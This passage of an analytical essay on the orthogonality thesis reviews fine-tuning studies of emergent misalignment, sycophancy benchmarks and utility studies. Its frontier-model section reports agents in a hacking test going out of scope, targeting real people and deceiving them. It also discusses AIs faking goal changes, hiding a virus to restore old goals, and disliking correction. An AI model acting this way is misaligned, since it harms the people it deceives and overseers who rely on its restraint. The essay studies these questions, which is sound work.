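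Millidge distinguishes orthogonality in design, which means that people can build a system for any goal, from orthogonality at runtime, which means that a finished system can switch between arbitrary goals while it operates. He claims only that orthogonality at runtime takes a lot of computation. The first kind can hold fully where the second doesn't hold at all, as in the town. A list for the hospital is no harder to write than a list for the station, but neither list can change its destination once it exists.

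Commenters told Millidge that orthogonality in design is the core of the thesis. Millidge accepted this, moved the distinction from a footnote into his main text, and said he needed a better name for his own subject, perhaps "well factoredness".

The commenters are right about the thesis, and their reply applies equally to dispositions, because a system can be a capable liar even if its lying cannot be separated from its skill. The difficulty of changing a disposition at runtime matters more to a developer who has a finished model and wants to change one disposition without damaging the rest. Another commenter suggests that large pretrained models have limited runtime orthogonality, in that they can pursue any goal a human might plausibly have, although further training on outcomes may weaken this ability. This suggestion resembles janus's prediction orthogonality thesis, restricted to plausible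 human goals.

A disposition can also make a system harder to design. If a driver must never pass a school, some journeys are unaffected, others get a little longer, and a house with a school at each end of its road becomes impossible to reach. A claim that a disposition adds "little extra cost" must therefore specify a range of tasks, just as a claim about capability must.

### Selection among competing systems

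The April 2026 essay *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* disputes the expectation that a system which reflects on itself and keeps improving will keep a crude goal it picked up in training. Drawing on the philosopher Nick Land, it argues that competition favours agents whose goals lead them to become more intelligent. It accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible and that intelligence does not produce human morality.

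The argument starts from the fact that a system has to represent its goal in terms of its own picture of the world, which changes as the system learns. "Paperclip" is a convenient category for people who buy stationery, but a system that understands the world through fundamental physics would have to keep translating it into new terms. The system would also have to keep treating paperclips as an end after learning that this goal was an accident of training, and reject changes to itself that would make its motives more adaptable. Rival systems that valued capability directly would not have these burdens.

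The usual reply is that a paperclip maximiser can pursue knowledge and computing power as means to paperclips. The essay grants this, but denies that it settles which kind of motivation lasts under competition. The reply is stronger than the essay allows, because competition acts on what systems do. Suppose one system reinvests everything and doubles its resources every year. A second spends a tenth of its resources on paperclips each year and reinvests the rest, so it grows by a factor of 1.8. After 50 years, the second system has

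$$\left(\frac{1.8}{2}\right)^{50}\approx 0.005$$

times the resources of the first, or about half a per cent. Now consider a third system, which makes no paperclips as long as it has rivals but is disposed to make nothing else once they are gone. It grows as fast as the first. Competition removes the habit of making paperclips now and leaves the disposition to make them later, unless merely keeping that disposition is expensive. The cost of translation might make it expensive, but the essay does not estimate how large that cost is.

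The essay's other evidence comes from human history. An urge to explore the next valley developed into mapping the cosmic microwave background, and a desire for status led to rockets and abstract mathematics. These examples suggest that goals can change a good deal as intelligence grows. They are weaker evidence that the changes all lead towards intelligence, since people still care about food and flirting, as the essay acknowledges.

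The April essay treats early victory as the central objection. A system with a crude goal could defeat all its rivals once and then prevent new ones from arising, so the goal would not have to survive endless competition. The essay answers that the winner would still have to watch for threats, repair itself and police its own descendants, all of which takes intelligence. But a paperclip maximiser could do all of this as a means to making paperclips. A commenter also doubts that staying dominant would be so hard, since the largest organised powers seem to have controlled a growing share of Earth's resources over time.

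Another commenter doubts that competition favours intelligence. Ants are very successful without much of it, and software agents that copy themselves using very few resources and take useful mechanisms from each other might do better by being fast, numerous and varied than by being clever. The reply is that ants are not competing to control the future, and that if they were, humans could change the ants' environment faster than the ants could adapt.

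Critics of the essay replied, much as Millidge's commenters had, that the orthogonality thesis never denied that some goals are more likely than others to emerge from competition. The essay lists findings that would count against its own claim, such as self-modifying systems that protect arbitrary goals, or narrow-minded agents that regularly beat agents optimising for intelligence. These findings concern how systems develop and compete, as one would expect for a claim about tendencies.

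Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, also appeals to selection but reaches a different conclusion. He argues that knowledge and values evolved together in animals, because perception and learning were useful only if they picked out what mattered for survival. He concludes that evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden". He thinks any intelligence in the real world needs a similar way to pick out what matters, because it can't examine everything that might be relevant to a decision (the frame problem). If a chess player has about 30 possible moves on each of 60 turns, there are $30^{60}\approx 4\times 10^{88}$ sequences to consider, more than there are particles in the universe.

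Language models avoid this problem by directly producing plausible continuations of human text, and Heylighen argues that they absorb human values in the process. A model asked to complete the sentence "Killing innocent people is" will almost certainly write that it is wrong. He thinks there is no chance that a model asked for a system that maximises paperclip production will propose human flesh as a raw material. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models.

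The chess example shows that a good player must ignore most possible moves, but not that the values guiding this selection must be good. A poisoner also has to tell relevant facts from irrelevant ones, though different facts are relevant to a poisoner than to a nurse. Human text also includes the thoughts of many villains, and in the middle of a crime novel a murder plan is a plausible continuation. Heylighen accepts that users may have criminal aims and may get around developers' safeguards. If they do, the model is both capable and serving bad ends, a combination that is possible according to the thesis.

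Heylighen is more persuasive when he argues that the effects of selection depend on the selection criteria. Natural selection made animals compete for resources and dominance. Users choose AI systems for their usefulness, which favours submissive and even flattering systems. But if AI agents could copy themselves with variations, the ones that spread best would multiply whether or not they were useful. Heylighen warns that such agents might evolve values that conflict with human ones, and might compete with people for resources such as electricity. Neither the flattering systems nor the self-copying agents pursue intelligence for its own sake, as the April essay would predict. Different environments eliminate different dispositions, and we can't tell which environment a system came from just by knowing that it is highly capable.

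### When other agents can see the goal

Other agents are part of the environment too, and their reactions to an agent's goal can leave that agent worse off. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, describe an AI that wants a person called Alice to play Nice instead of Mean, and promises her a reward if she does. Suppose, for illustration, that Nice is worth 10 to the AI and giving the reward reduces that by 3. Once Alice has played Nice, the AI gets 10 if it keeps the reward and 7 if it hands it over, so it does better by keeping it. Alice foresees this and plays Mean, so the AI gets 0.

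Suppose the AI now rewrites its utility function so that breaking a promise lowers its utility by 5, and lets Alice see the change. Keeping the reward would leave it with only 5, so it will pay. Alice can therefore safely play Nice, and the AI ends up with 7 even by its original utility function, which is more than it would have got by keeping that function.

An AI has a reason to change its utility function if it cares how others will treat it, if they can at least partly observe that function, and if the change looks worthwhile according to its current function. A more intelligent AI will probably understand the game theory better and choose different changes. Its goals will then depend on its intelligence, which Miller and colleagues see as a violation of the orthogonality thesis.

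The violation affects only what Miller and colleagues call the strong thesis, that almost any pair of intelligence level and goal is compatible in *every* environment. Their weak thesis requires only that each pair is compatible in *some* environment. (Arbital uses the same two words for a different distinction, about whether an odd goal makes an agent less efficient.) An AI far more powerful than everyone around it has no reason to change its goals for their benefit, so Miller and colleagues accept that the full thesis holds there. An AI that faces a few agents powerful enough to matter will probably change its goals somewhat.

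The pressure is greatest when many equally advanced AIs compete for scarce resources and falling slightly behind is fatal. Let $p$ be the share of an AI's utility function that it devotes to influencing other agents, for example by being a trustworthy ally. If a higher $p$ always brings more resources, every AI has to raise its $p$ to keep up, and $p$ approaches 1 unless they can agree on a limit. The survivors might end up with nearly the same utility function, or they might settle into a mixture of types, because an aggressive AI does well against passive ones and badly against others like itself.

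This pressure sometimes favours dishonesty. In another of their examples, an AI has to defend a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker will leave a strong castle alone and destroy a weak one, but if it can't tell which it is facing, it will only raid the fields. An AI that cannot lie will announce that its castle is strong whenever that is true, so the attacker can infer from its silence that the castle is weak. If the AI loses 10 points when the castle is destroyed and 2 when the fields are raided, the honest AI loses 5 on average, while an AI that everyone knows to be a liar loses 2.

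Alice and the attacker care about the AI's utility function only as evidence of what the AI will do. The AI would therefore do better still if it could make others believe in a change that was fake or temporary. Miller and colleagues suggest that it might hide a virus near its own code that would later restore its old goals. Other agents would know this and look for evidence that is hard to fake. If they are bad at finding such evidence, competition will change how the AI behaves while they are checking, but may leave its other dispositions unchanged.

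## What trained models show about capability and disposition

Experiments on trained models can bear on the dispositional version in two ways. Researchers can hold a model's capability fixed and change its dispositions, or they can compare models of different capability and see whether their dispositions also differ. With the first method, one clear case is enough to support a possibility claim. If further training makes a polite model vicious and leaves its skills intact, that level of skill is compatible with both dispositions. The second method bears on tendency claims, such as the claim that capability carries no information about disposition, and requires many models, preferably from developers who don't share training data. Neither method can settle what is possible at capability levels no model has reached.

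### Changing the dispositions of one model

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that they could change the dispositions of OpenAI's GPT-4o by fine-tuning it (training the finished model a little further) on insecure code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes the data as 6,000 requests for Python programs, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The resulting model also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that it told users to electrocute themselves and suggested violence as a way to make money quickly. Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment*.

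The rate of bad answers depended heavily on the questions. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) report a rate of 20 per cent on eight questions that Betley's team picked afterwards for their interesting results, and 6 per cent on 48 questions that the team had fixed in advance.

The team also ran two controls, which *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises. Fine-tuning on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code that the conversation presented as educational. So the effect seems to depend on the apparent reason for writing the insecure code as well as on the code itself. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports the same effect from fine-tuning on incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice.

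These results bear on the orthogonality thesis only if the model kept its capability, because a confused model will also give bad advice. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight openly available models on 13 datasets and tested each of the 104 resulting models for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and discrimination. They left out test questions on the subject of the fine-tuning. To check whether the models had kept their capability, they measured it separately with multiple-choice questions, arithmetic problems and tests of following instructions.

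If $r_b(M)$ is the rate of behaviour $b$ in the original model and $r_b(M')$ is the rate after fine-tuning, their measure of change is

$$\Delta_b=\frac{r_b(M')-r_b(M)}{1-r_b(M)}$$

$\Delta_b$ is the share of the possible deterioration that happened. If a model deceives in 50 per cent of its answers before fine-tuning and 70 per cent afterwards, $\Delta_b$ is $0.2/0.5=0.4$.

Six of the eight models stayed, on average, within 1.7 percentage points of their original capability. One of them, Llama-3.3-70B, had an average shift of 0.31 across the eight behaviours, but its answers also became less coherent, and the researchers scored behaviour only on the coherent ones. Gemma-4-31B is a clearer example because its capability and coherence both changed by less than one point, while its shift on deception was 0.43. When the researchers fine-tuned models on the same prompts with good answers, the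 shifts were close to zero.

This is good evidence for the possibility claim at these levels of capability, since models with the same skills had noticeably different profiles. It also suggests that some profiles are easy to install, because fine-tuning on a few thousand examples takes far fewer resources than building a model. The evidence does not extend to every profile or every model. Ministral-3-14B changed most, with an average shift of 0.57, but it lost nearly seven points of capability, so some of its bad answers may reflect lost competence. Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed, and Domingues and colleagues suspect that their fine-tuning method left much of its unusual architecture untouched.

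### Whether dispositions come in bundles

The dispositional version of the thesis covers any combination of dispositions, such as carelessness about security together with scrupulous honesty. Emergent misalignment suggests that training does not combine dispositions so freely, since models fine-tuned on one bad habit also developed others.

The link between these behaviours is fairly loose. Across the 104 fine-tuned models, the rate of bad answers to Betley's eight questions accounts for about 60 per cent of the variation in the eight-part profiles. Domingues and colleagues found 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates, and in 68 per cent of these pairs the shifts on at least one behaviour differed by more than 0.20. Deception was the hardest behaviour to predict from this rate. Schreiber and Goldstein likewise found 15 cases in which fine-tuning on insecure code made a model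 either broadly misaligned or less truthful, and only five in which it did both.

Schreiber and Goldstein also separated insecure coding from broad misalignment by stopping training early. They saved copies of each model during fine-tuning and compared training on insecure code with training on secure code. Where broad misalignment appeared, the models had already learned 93 per cent of the insecure-coding task on average. A copy saved just before that point writes insecure code without being broadly misaligned. OpenAI does not give outsiders such copies of GPT-4o, so for that model they lowered the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the weights. This removed 76.5 per cent of the misalignment and kept 97.7 per cent of the performance on the task.

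Early stopping didn't work for models fine-tuned on reckless medical advice. All 12 became broadly misaligned, and no stopping point avoided this while keeping 90 per cent of the task performance. This is partly because the test included questions about human safety, which are close in meaning to questions about patients. A model that has learned to be careless with patients has already learned some of the behaviour scored as misalignment.

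Researchers have competing explanations for why the dispositions occur together. One is that fine-tuning strengthens a villainous character that the model already learned to imitate from human text, much as a prompt can select one of janus's simulacra. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue against this in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They found that the closer a question was to the fine-tuning data in the original model's internal representation, the more evil the fine-tuned model's answers were. The correlation between distance and evil answers averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They also found no general direction of misalignment inside the networks that carried over from one fine-tuned model to another.

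If the villain explanation is right, dispositions that human authors tend to give to the same character will be hard to separate. If Li and colleagues are right, the dispositions that appear together depend on the training data, and a developer could get a different combination by choosing different examples. In both cases, the bundling is evidence against the claim that training can install any profile with little extra effort. It is still compatible with the possibility claim, and the early-stopped models show that at least one of the separated combinations exists.

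It is less clear whether larger models are easier to corrupt. Schreiber and Goldstein tested 12 open models on insecure code and found consistent misalignment in only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Across those models and GPT-4o, the correlation between size and the strength of the effect was 0.67, and with medical advice it was 0.90. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size, but the two results are compatible because their largest model has 70 billion parameters and the correlation for insecure code depends on models above 200 billion. Size is only a rough proxy for capability, but nothing here suggests that greater capability protects a model's good dispositions from further training.

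### Comparing models of different capability

Fine-tuning experiments show how someone can deliberately change a model. Finding out whether capability and disposition go together in the models that developers release requires comparing many of them. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) compared 26 chat models. It combined their results on 12 capability tests into one score, a weighted sum chosen to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. It then ranked the models by this score and by their results on various safety tests, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means identical rankings and −1 means opposite ones.

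| Test (a higher score is safer) | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations in everyday situations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Three jailbreak tests | Resisting prompts designed to get round safeguards | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text adventure games | −0.50 |
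| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

The two strong positive correlations provide little evidence about disposition. ETHICS tests whether a model can recognise that an act is wrong. This is a capability, and a model that has it could still help with the act. Ren and colleagues draw a similar line between tests of moral knowledge and tests of propensity, though they warn against trusting such distinctions without measurement. On the tests that come closer to measuring disposition, the more capable models did worse. The claim that capability carries no information about disposition was therefore false for this group of models, since knowing only that a model was highly capable was a reason to expect more flattery from it.

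The correlation doesn't mean that capability caused the flattery. Developers may have trained their best models harder on ratings from users who liked being agreed with. The models are also old, with Llama-3 70B among the most capable, and nobody seems to have directly repeated the exercise with models from 2025 or 2026. The claim can be true of one population of models and false of another, so the 2024 correlations are a poor guide to current models.

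Several of the same researchers took a different approach in 2025. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs of described outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They drew the pairs from a list of 500 outcomes, put each question in both orders, and sampled the answers repeatedly. They then fitted a utility model that gives every outcome $x$ a mean value $m_x$ and a variance $v_x$. The predicted choice between $x$ and $y$ depends on the gap between their means, measured against their combined spread:

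$$z=\frac{m_x-m_y}{\sqrt{v_x+v_y}}$$

The probability of choosing $x$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. If the parrot has a mean of 1, the property right has a mean of 0, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the parrot about 84 per cent of the time.

This utility model predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Larger models were also less likely to make cyclic choices, such as choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A. For the largest, the probability of a cycle among three outcomes was below 1 per cent. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

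The utilities of the more capable models also resembled one another more. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that this is because developers train the models on much the same text. If so, an equally capable model trained on different data might rank the outcomes quite differently. The convergence would then refute the claim that capability and disposition are uncorrelated, but not the orthogonality thesis, since it would not show that intelligence itself leads to particular values.

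Forced choices may also make a model's preferences look more complete than they are. A model that has to reply "A" or "B" cannot report one of Thornley's preferential gaps, and if it splits its answers evenly, the utility model treats it as indifferent. Distinguishing a gap from indifference would require adding a small bonus to one option, like the dollar in the egg and album example.

To study corrigibility, Mazeika and colleagues described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed, and asked the model to rank those futures. The larger the model, the more it disliked reversals of its strong preferences. This is weak support for the researchers at MIRI who expect capable systems to resist correction, because a model can state a preference about a described future without trying to stop anyone from making the change. Mazeika and colleagues say their results do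 not show present models actively resisting.

### Coherent preferences and incoherent errors

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) reports that models become more incoherent the longer they reason, and that larger models are sometimes more incoherent than smaller ones. This seems to contradict the previous paper's conclusion, but both can be right because they measure different things.

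Hägele and colleagues give a model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split its error into two parts. Bias is how far its average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Their measure is the share of the error that comes from variance:

$$\text{error-incoherence}=\frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}}$$

Suppose the correct answer to a question is 10. A model that always answers 12 has a squared bias of 4 and no variance, so its error-incoherence is 0. A model that answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half is right on average and has a variance of 4, so its error-incoherence is 1. Both models have an average squared error of 4, but only the first is wrong in a consistent direction, as a system with the wrong goal might be.

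Error-incoherence is the proportion of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even as the model's answers become steadier. A weak model with a squared bias of 6 and a variance of 4 has an error-incoherence of 0.4. A stronger model with a squared bias of 0.1 and a variance of 0.9 scores 0.9, although its answers vary much less. As models in the Qwen3 family grew, they made fewer errors overall. Variance made up a smaller share of their remaining error on easy questions and tended to make up a larger share on the hardest ones, though the trend for the hardest was noisy. There is firmer evidence that longer reasoning or longer sequences of actions went with a larger share of variance in science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. For science and programming, this held even when the researchers compared attempts at the same task.

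Mazeika and colleagues average over repeated answers before looking for a pattern, which removes much of the scatter that Hägele and colleagues measure. Mazeika and colleagues also use questions that have no correct answer and can be answered in one word. A model could therefore rank 500 outcomes consistently on average and still fail at long tasks in a different way each time. If a disposition comes in degrees, its profile should include both the average response and how much the responses vary. For example, Hägele and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4 responded differently in nearly every sample to a question about being disconnected. It would be misleading to describe that model as simply for or against being disconnected.

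Hägele and colleagues expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal. They caution that the training objective in their tasks was essentially the intended one. The researchers expect bias to dominate as models improve if developers reward the wrong thing, because a capable model will then pursue it reliably.

### Frontier models under test

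Evidence from the most capable models of 2026 is less clear-cut. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, which had to break into simulated networks and retrieve a piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions, across 10 of the runs, in which an agent went beyond the exercise and targeted real people or organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Some of the actions involved attempts to deceive people. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

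Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs and Sol in one of its 35. The runs were not independent, so they don't give reliable rates for comparing the two models' dispositions. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, and later agents found and used material that earlier ones had left online.

The conditions were also unusual, because AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that developers normally use to block dangerous hacking. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not finish without leaving the permitted area, but agents also overstepped in runs where they had the instructions they needed. OpenAI notes that the prompt listed the permitted networks and named several systems as out of scope. AISI says it did not specifically tell the agents not to use the open internet or deceive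 people. It also cannot yet say when the agents understood that their targets were real.

Showing that a behavior is possible doesn't require a reliable estimate of how often it occurs. Under some conditions, at least one highly capable model will deceive strangers to finish a task, even though its developer trained it to behave well. AISI's explanation is that the agent kept looking for another way through a hard problem, which fits Soares's account of what long tasks require better than it fits random failure. But AISI had given the agent its goal, so the case is evidence about the means a model will use, not about a goal of its own.

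AISI has also tested a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra. Socket, a software security company, reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that Astra attempted supply-chain attacks against simulated open-source maintainers. Such attacks reach their victims through software they rely on.

Harding and Sharadin's distinction between trying and succeeding matters when comparing models on such a test. Suppose two models each attempt an attack in 30 per cent of runs, but one succeeds in 90 per cent of its attempts and the other in 20 per cent. The first completes an attack in 27 per cent of runs and the second in 6 per cent, although they differ only in capability. To compare their restraint, testers have to count attempts as well as completed attacks.

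In other tests, Astra behaved better than Sol. OpenAI says that in realistic browsing and office work Astra is much less likely to take harmful actions such as making unauthorised transactions or getting round controls. In a simulation of ordinary use, Socket reports 34 serious warnings for Astra across 54,218 tasks, and 73 for Sol. But Astra searched for passwords and other credentials more often than Sol did in that simulation. Which model is better behaved therefore depends on how much weight each situation gets, and an average over ordinary office tasks gives almost none to a hacking exercise with the filters off.

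## Whether the restated thesis still blocks the step from intelligence to benevolence

The fine-tuning experiments show that bad conduct is compatible with the capability of today's models. People who expect a superintelligence to be benevolent can accept this, because they have in mind a system intelligent enough to understand why it ought to behave well. Their reasoning goes roughly as follows:

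1. A sufficiently intelligent system will know what is morally right.
2. Knowing what is right gives a system a motive to do it.
3. That motive will govern what the system does.
4. So a sufficiently intelligent system will act rightly.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, identifies three contested philosophical positions behind the step from intelligence to benevolence. Moral realism is the view that there are objective moral truths. Moral cognitivism, as he uses the term, adds that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and moral internalism adds that an agent which knows them is compelled to act on them. He calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and doubts that it is true. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, cites a 2020 survey in which about 65 per cent of specialists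 in the field accepted or leaned towards realism and about 41 per cent towards internalism. If the two views were independent, about 27 per cent would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the true share is probably lower.

The conclusion is also less reassuring than it sounds. Häggström recalls a case from Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* in which maximising pleasure is objectively right. A perfectly moral superintelligence might then convert all available matter, including human brains, into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram.

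The utility version of the orthogonality thesis conflicts with the path from intelligence to motive. If a highly intelligent agent can have almost any final goal, it must be possible for such an agent either not to learn what is right or to learn it and not care. The dispositional version conflicts with the conclusion itself. Let $x$ range over possible systems, let $L$ be the required capability, and let $R(x)$ mean that $x$ acts rightly. The conclusion of the inference is

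$$\forall x\,[K(x)\ge L \;\rightarrow\; R(x)]$$

and its critics need

$$\exists x\,[K(x)\ge L \;\wedge\; \neg R(x)]$$

The dispositional thesis and the inference from intelligence to benevolence are negations of each other, so citing the thesis against someone who accepts the inference only contradicts them. Because the thesis is qualified by "almost", they can also reply that bad conduct is one of the few profiles that high capability excludes. A critic of the inference has to describe a capable, badly behaved system and give independent reasons to think it possible.

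### Building a badly behaved system

Armstrong's argument about oracles can be adapted for this purpose. An oracle, in his sense, is a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world, such as what would happen if someone took a certain action. Suppose its builders attach it to a human-level AI with some goal G. The human-level AI queries the oracle about each available action and takes the one that best achieves G. The combined system is a superintelligence with goal G.

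A few lines of code could replace the human-level AI, so the argument no longer depends on a component with a goal. The code goes through a list of actions, queries the oracle for how many people each would kill, and carries out the one with the highest number. If an operator types in another quantity, such as loaves of bread baked, the system chooses actions for that just as skilfully. Testers can therefore discover its full capability with a prompt, as the repaired thesis requires. If nobody types anything, the system kills people, although the code doesn't want deaths and the oracle only answers questions.

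Someone who accepts the inference will reply that the oracle will refuse to answer because it is intelligent enough to see what the code is doing. Armstrong finds this hard to believe. Every superintelligence must be able to predict the results of actions, and it would be strange if a system had this skill only while it had certain goals.

He also suggests ways to get around a moral AI's objections. One is to promise it something very good in return for spending a day pursuing G, switch it off that evening, and make the same offer to a fresh copy the next morning. He admits these tricks might not work on every system. But a policy cannot respond to a fact that leaves no trace in its history, so the oracle is hard to protect. If it would tell a safety inspector how a dam might fail, it will tell anyone who can send it exactly the same messages. An oracle that also refused the inspector would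 be of little use for protecting dams.

Armstrong also quotes a commentator who asked how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry. The argument is not a proof, because it assumes that people could build an oracle that doesn't care how others use its answers. But anyone who infers benevolence from intelligence has to deny that assumption, and the denial looks harder to defend than the vague idea that wisdom comes with intelligence.

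### Bostrom's replies without goals

Bostrom defends the utility version by attacking the premises of the objection that some beliefs motivate by themselves. *Superintelligence 9*, a reading-group guide to his later book, reproduces John Danaher's statement of this objection: certain true beliefs necessarily motivate whoever holds them, and more intelligent agents have more true beliefs, so there are goals a superintelligent agent must have and others it cannot have.

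The objection fails if David Hume was right that a belief cannot move anyone to act without a desire. Bostrom welcomes this support but also describes three ways the orthogonality thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. An agent might have standing desires strong enough to override any motivation from its moral beliefs. An agent might be highly intelligent without having the beliefs that would motivate it. Or a mind might be so alien that it has no clear counterpart to human beliefs and desires.

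Bostrom's reply about overriding desires still works without final goals if the system has any tendency, whether or not it is a desire, that overrides a moral belief whenever the two conflict. For example, a patient may sincerely resolve not to blink when the optician touches their eye, and blink anyway. Danaher expects committed moral realists to reject Bostrom's original reply, because they will say that moral beliefs override everything else. A commenter on the reading guide thinks the reply is practically Hume's theory again, since a motive that always loses to other motives might as well not exist. Neither objection has much force against a reflex, which can operate whatever the agent is motivated to do.

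The reply about missing beliefs needs no change, because it doesn't mention goals. Bostrom also gives a stronger version, in which an agent could be superb at planning and prediction but lack some faculty needed to grasp the moral facts, even if any fully rational agent would grasp them and act on them. Danaher thinks this is hard to refute, since Bostrom only has to show that high intelligence does not guarantee true beliefs about morality. The reply is less convincing for a system that writes excellent essays on ethics, because that system can evidently work out the answers to moral questions. A critic of the inference from intelligence to benevolence would do better to argue that those answers don't motivate the system.

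The reply about alien minds gains the most when the thesis is restated without goals. Bostrom requires that builders could still give such a mind any final goal, which is an odd condition for something with no clear counterpart to a desire. The dispositional version drops this condition. A system without beliefs has no moral beliefs to motivate it, and it may still have harmful dispositions. Danaher finds it hard to imagine an AI without any counterpart to beliefs or desires, and he is probably right about beliefs, because a highly capable system has to keep track of the world somehow. A system with something like beliefs but nothing like desires is easier to imagine. Moral knowledge could improve its conduct only by creating a motive where there had been none.

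### Two senses of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object to an argument that AI could destroy humanity. Its premises are that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that the orthogonality thesis is true. Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each, which would make the argument invalid. They think an AI would need *general* intelligence to escape human control. This is like human intelligence but greater, and includes the ability to step back from a task. The orthogonality thesis, in their view, is plausible only for *instrumental* intelligence, the means-ends skill that Bostrom has in mind.

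One of Müller and Cannon's examples is a chess computer that sets out to improve its play and realises that it needs more electricity, more computing power and perhaps a world without humans. They ask why a system that can look this far beyond the chessboard would not also consider whether winning at chess matters. They find it arbitrary that, in the usual stories, a superhuman Go program can think that it will not win if someone turns it off, but not that some things are more important than winning at Go.

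Häggström replies that being able to consider a thought is different from being able to conclude that it is true. A superintelligent Go program can consider everything that a human can, but greater intelligence makes a system less likely to reach a false conclusion, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "important" means "leads to more wins at Go", as it might for this program, then nothing is more important than winning, and an intelligent program will not believe otherwise.

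Müller and Cannon list four ways in which a generally intelligent agent might keep a bad goal. It might be unable to reflect on its goals, able to reflect but not inclined to, willing to reflect but never to revise its goals, or willing to revise them but not to act on the result. They say that all four conflict with how humans sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly. But the human example doesn't show that every intelligent agent must do the same, and the orthogonality thesis needs only one possible agent that keeps its bad goal in one of these ways.

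They also suggest that a defender could say no goal is better than any other, which would make reflection on goals pointless. Defenders don't have to go that far. Arbital states explicitly that the orthogonality thesis does not assert moral relativism. Making paperclips could be an objectively terrible final goal, and some possible agent could still pursue it.

Häggström expects a superintelligence to be able to reflect on its final goal but rarely to revise it. If a paperclip maximiser wonders whether to preserve ecosystems instead, it will compare the two goals by the number of paperclips each would produce. It might agree to switch if a more powerful AI offered it $10^{17}$ paperclips to do so and threatened to destroy it otherwise, but not because ecosystems are more valuable. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked why such an intelligent machine couldn't rise above this narrow view. Häggström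 answered that if it did, its goal had never really been to maximise paperclips. He later concedes that this is slightly circular, because it assumes that such stable final goals are possible, which the Tall Order would rule out.

When the thesis is stated without final goals, Müller and Cannon's charge of ambiguity no longer applies, because "capability" has the same meaning in a premise about escaping human control as in a premise about which dispositions are possible. Their question about reflection remains, and Häggström's answer to it no longer works, because a system with no final goal has no fixed standard that would lead it to reject a change in its dispositions. Reflection might therefore change them more easily, but that gives no reason to expect a change for the better. Häggström, developing a suggestion from Armstrong, describes an intermediate possibility in which reflection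 leads different systems to a limited number of stable end points, some good and some bad. Developers would then have to make sure that a system started near a good one.

The restated thesis also allows an AI to revise its goals and then fail to act on them. Häggström rules this out because he takes an AI's goals to be whatever it acts towards. But suppose a sales model tells anyone who asks that it is wrong to sell pensioners insurance they don't need. It drafts a better sales policy, and then sells unnecessary insurance to the next pensioner. What it writes about its aims and what it does to customers are different dispositions, and skill at ethical reasoning may improve only what it writes. Müller and Cannon discuss moral insight without moral motivation, but they think that anyone who assumes it has discarded the orthogonality thesis. The dispositional version of the thesis includes this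 combination.

### Whether a badly behaved system is truly intelligent

One could also defend the inference by denying that a badly behaved system is truly intelligent. Bostrom discusses a man imagined by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who cares about his future pain in the normal way unless it will happen on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain next Wednesday. Parfit argued that this preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but says the man could still be excellent at prediction and planning, including arranging his dental work for Tuesdays.

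A similar issue arises with strong internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it. Dung considers *amoralists*, such as a professor of moral philosophy who gives excellent ethical advice and feels no inclination to follow it. Strong internalists usually accept that there could be such people, but deny that they are making genuine moral judgements. Suppose that a superintelligence announces that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips. This is compatible with strong internalism, which implies only that the announcement did not express a genuine moral judgement.

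The inference therefore uses "moral knowledge" ambiguously, and Müller and Cannon find a similar ambiguity in the argument for AI risk. If moral knowledge is the ability to answer moral questions correctly, intelligence may well bring it, but it need not motivate anyone. If moral knowledge must motivate by definition, it is doubtful that intelligence brings it.

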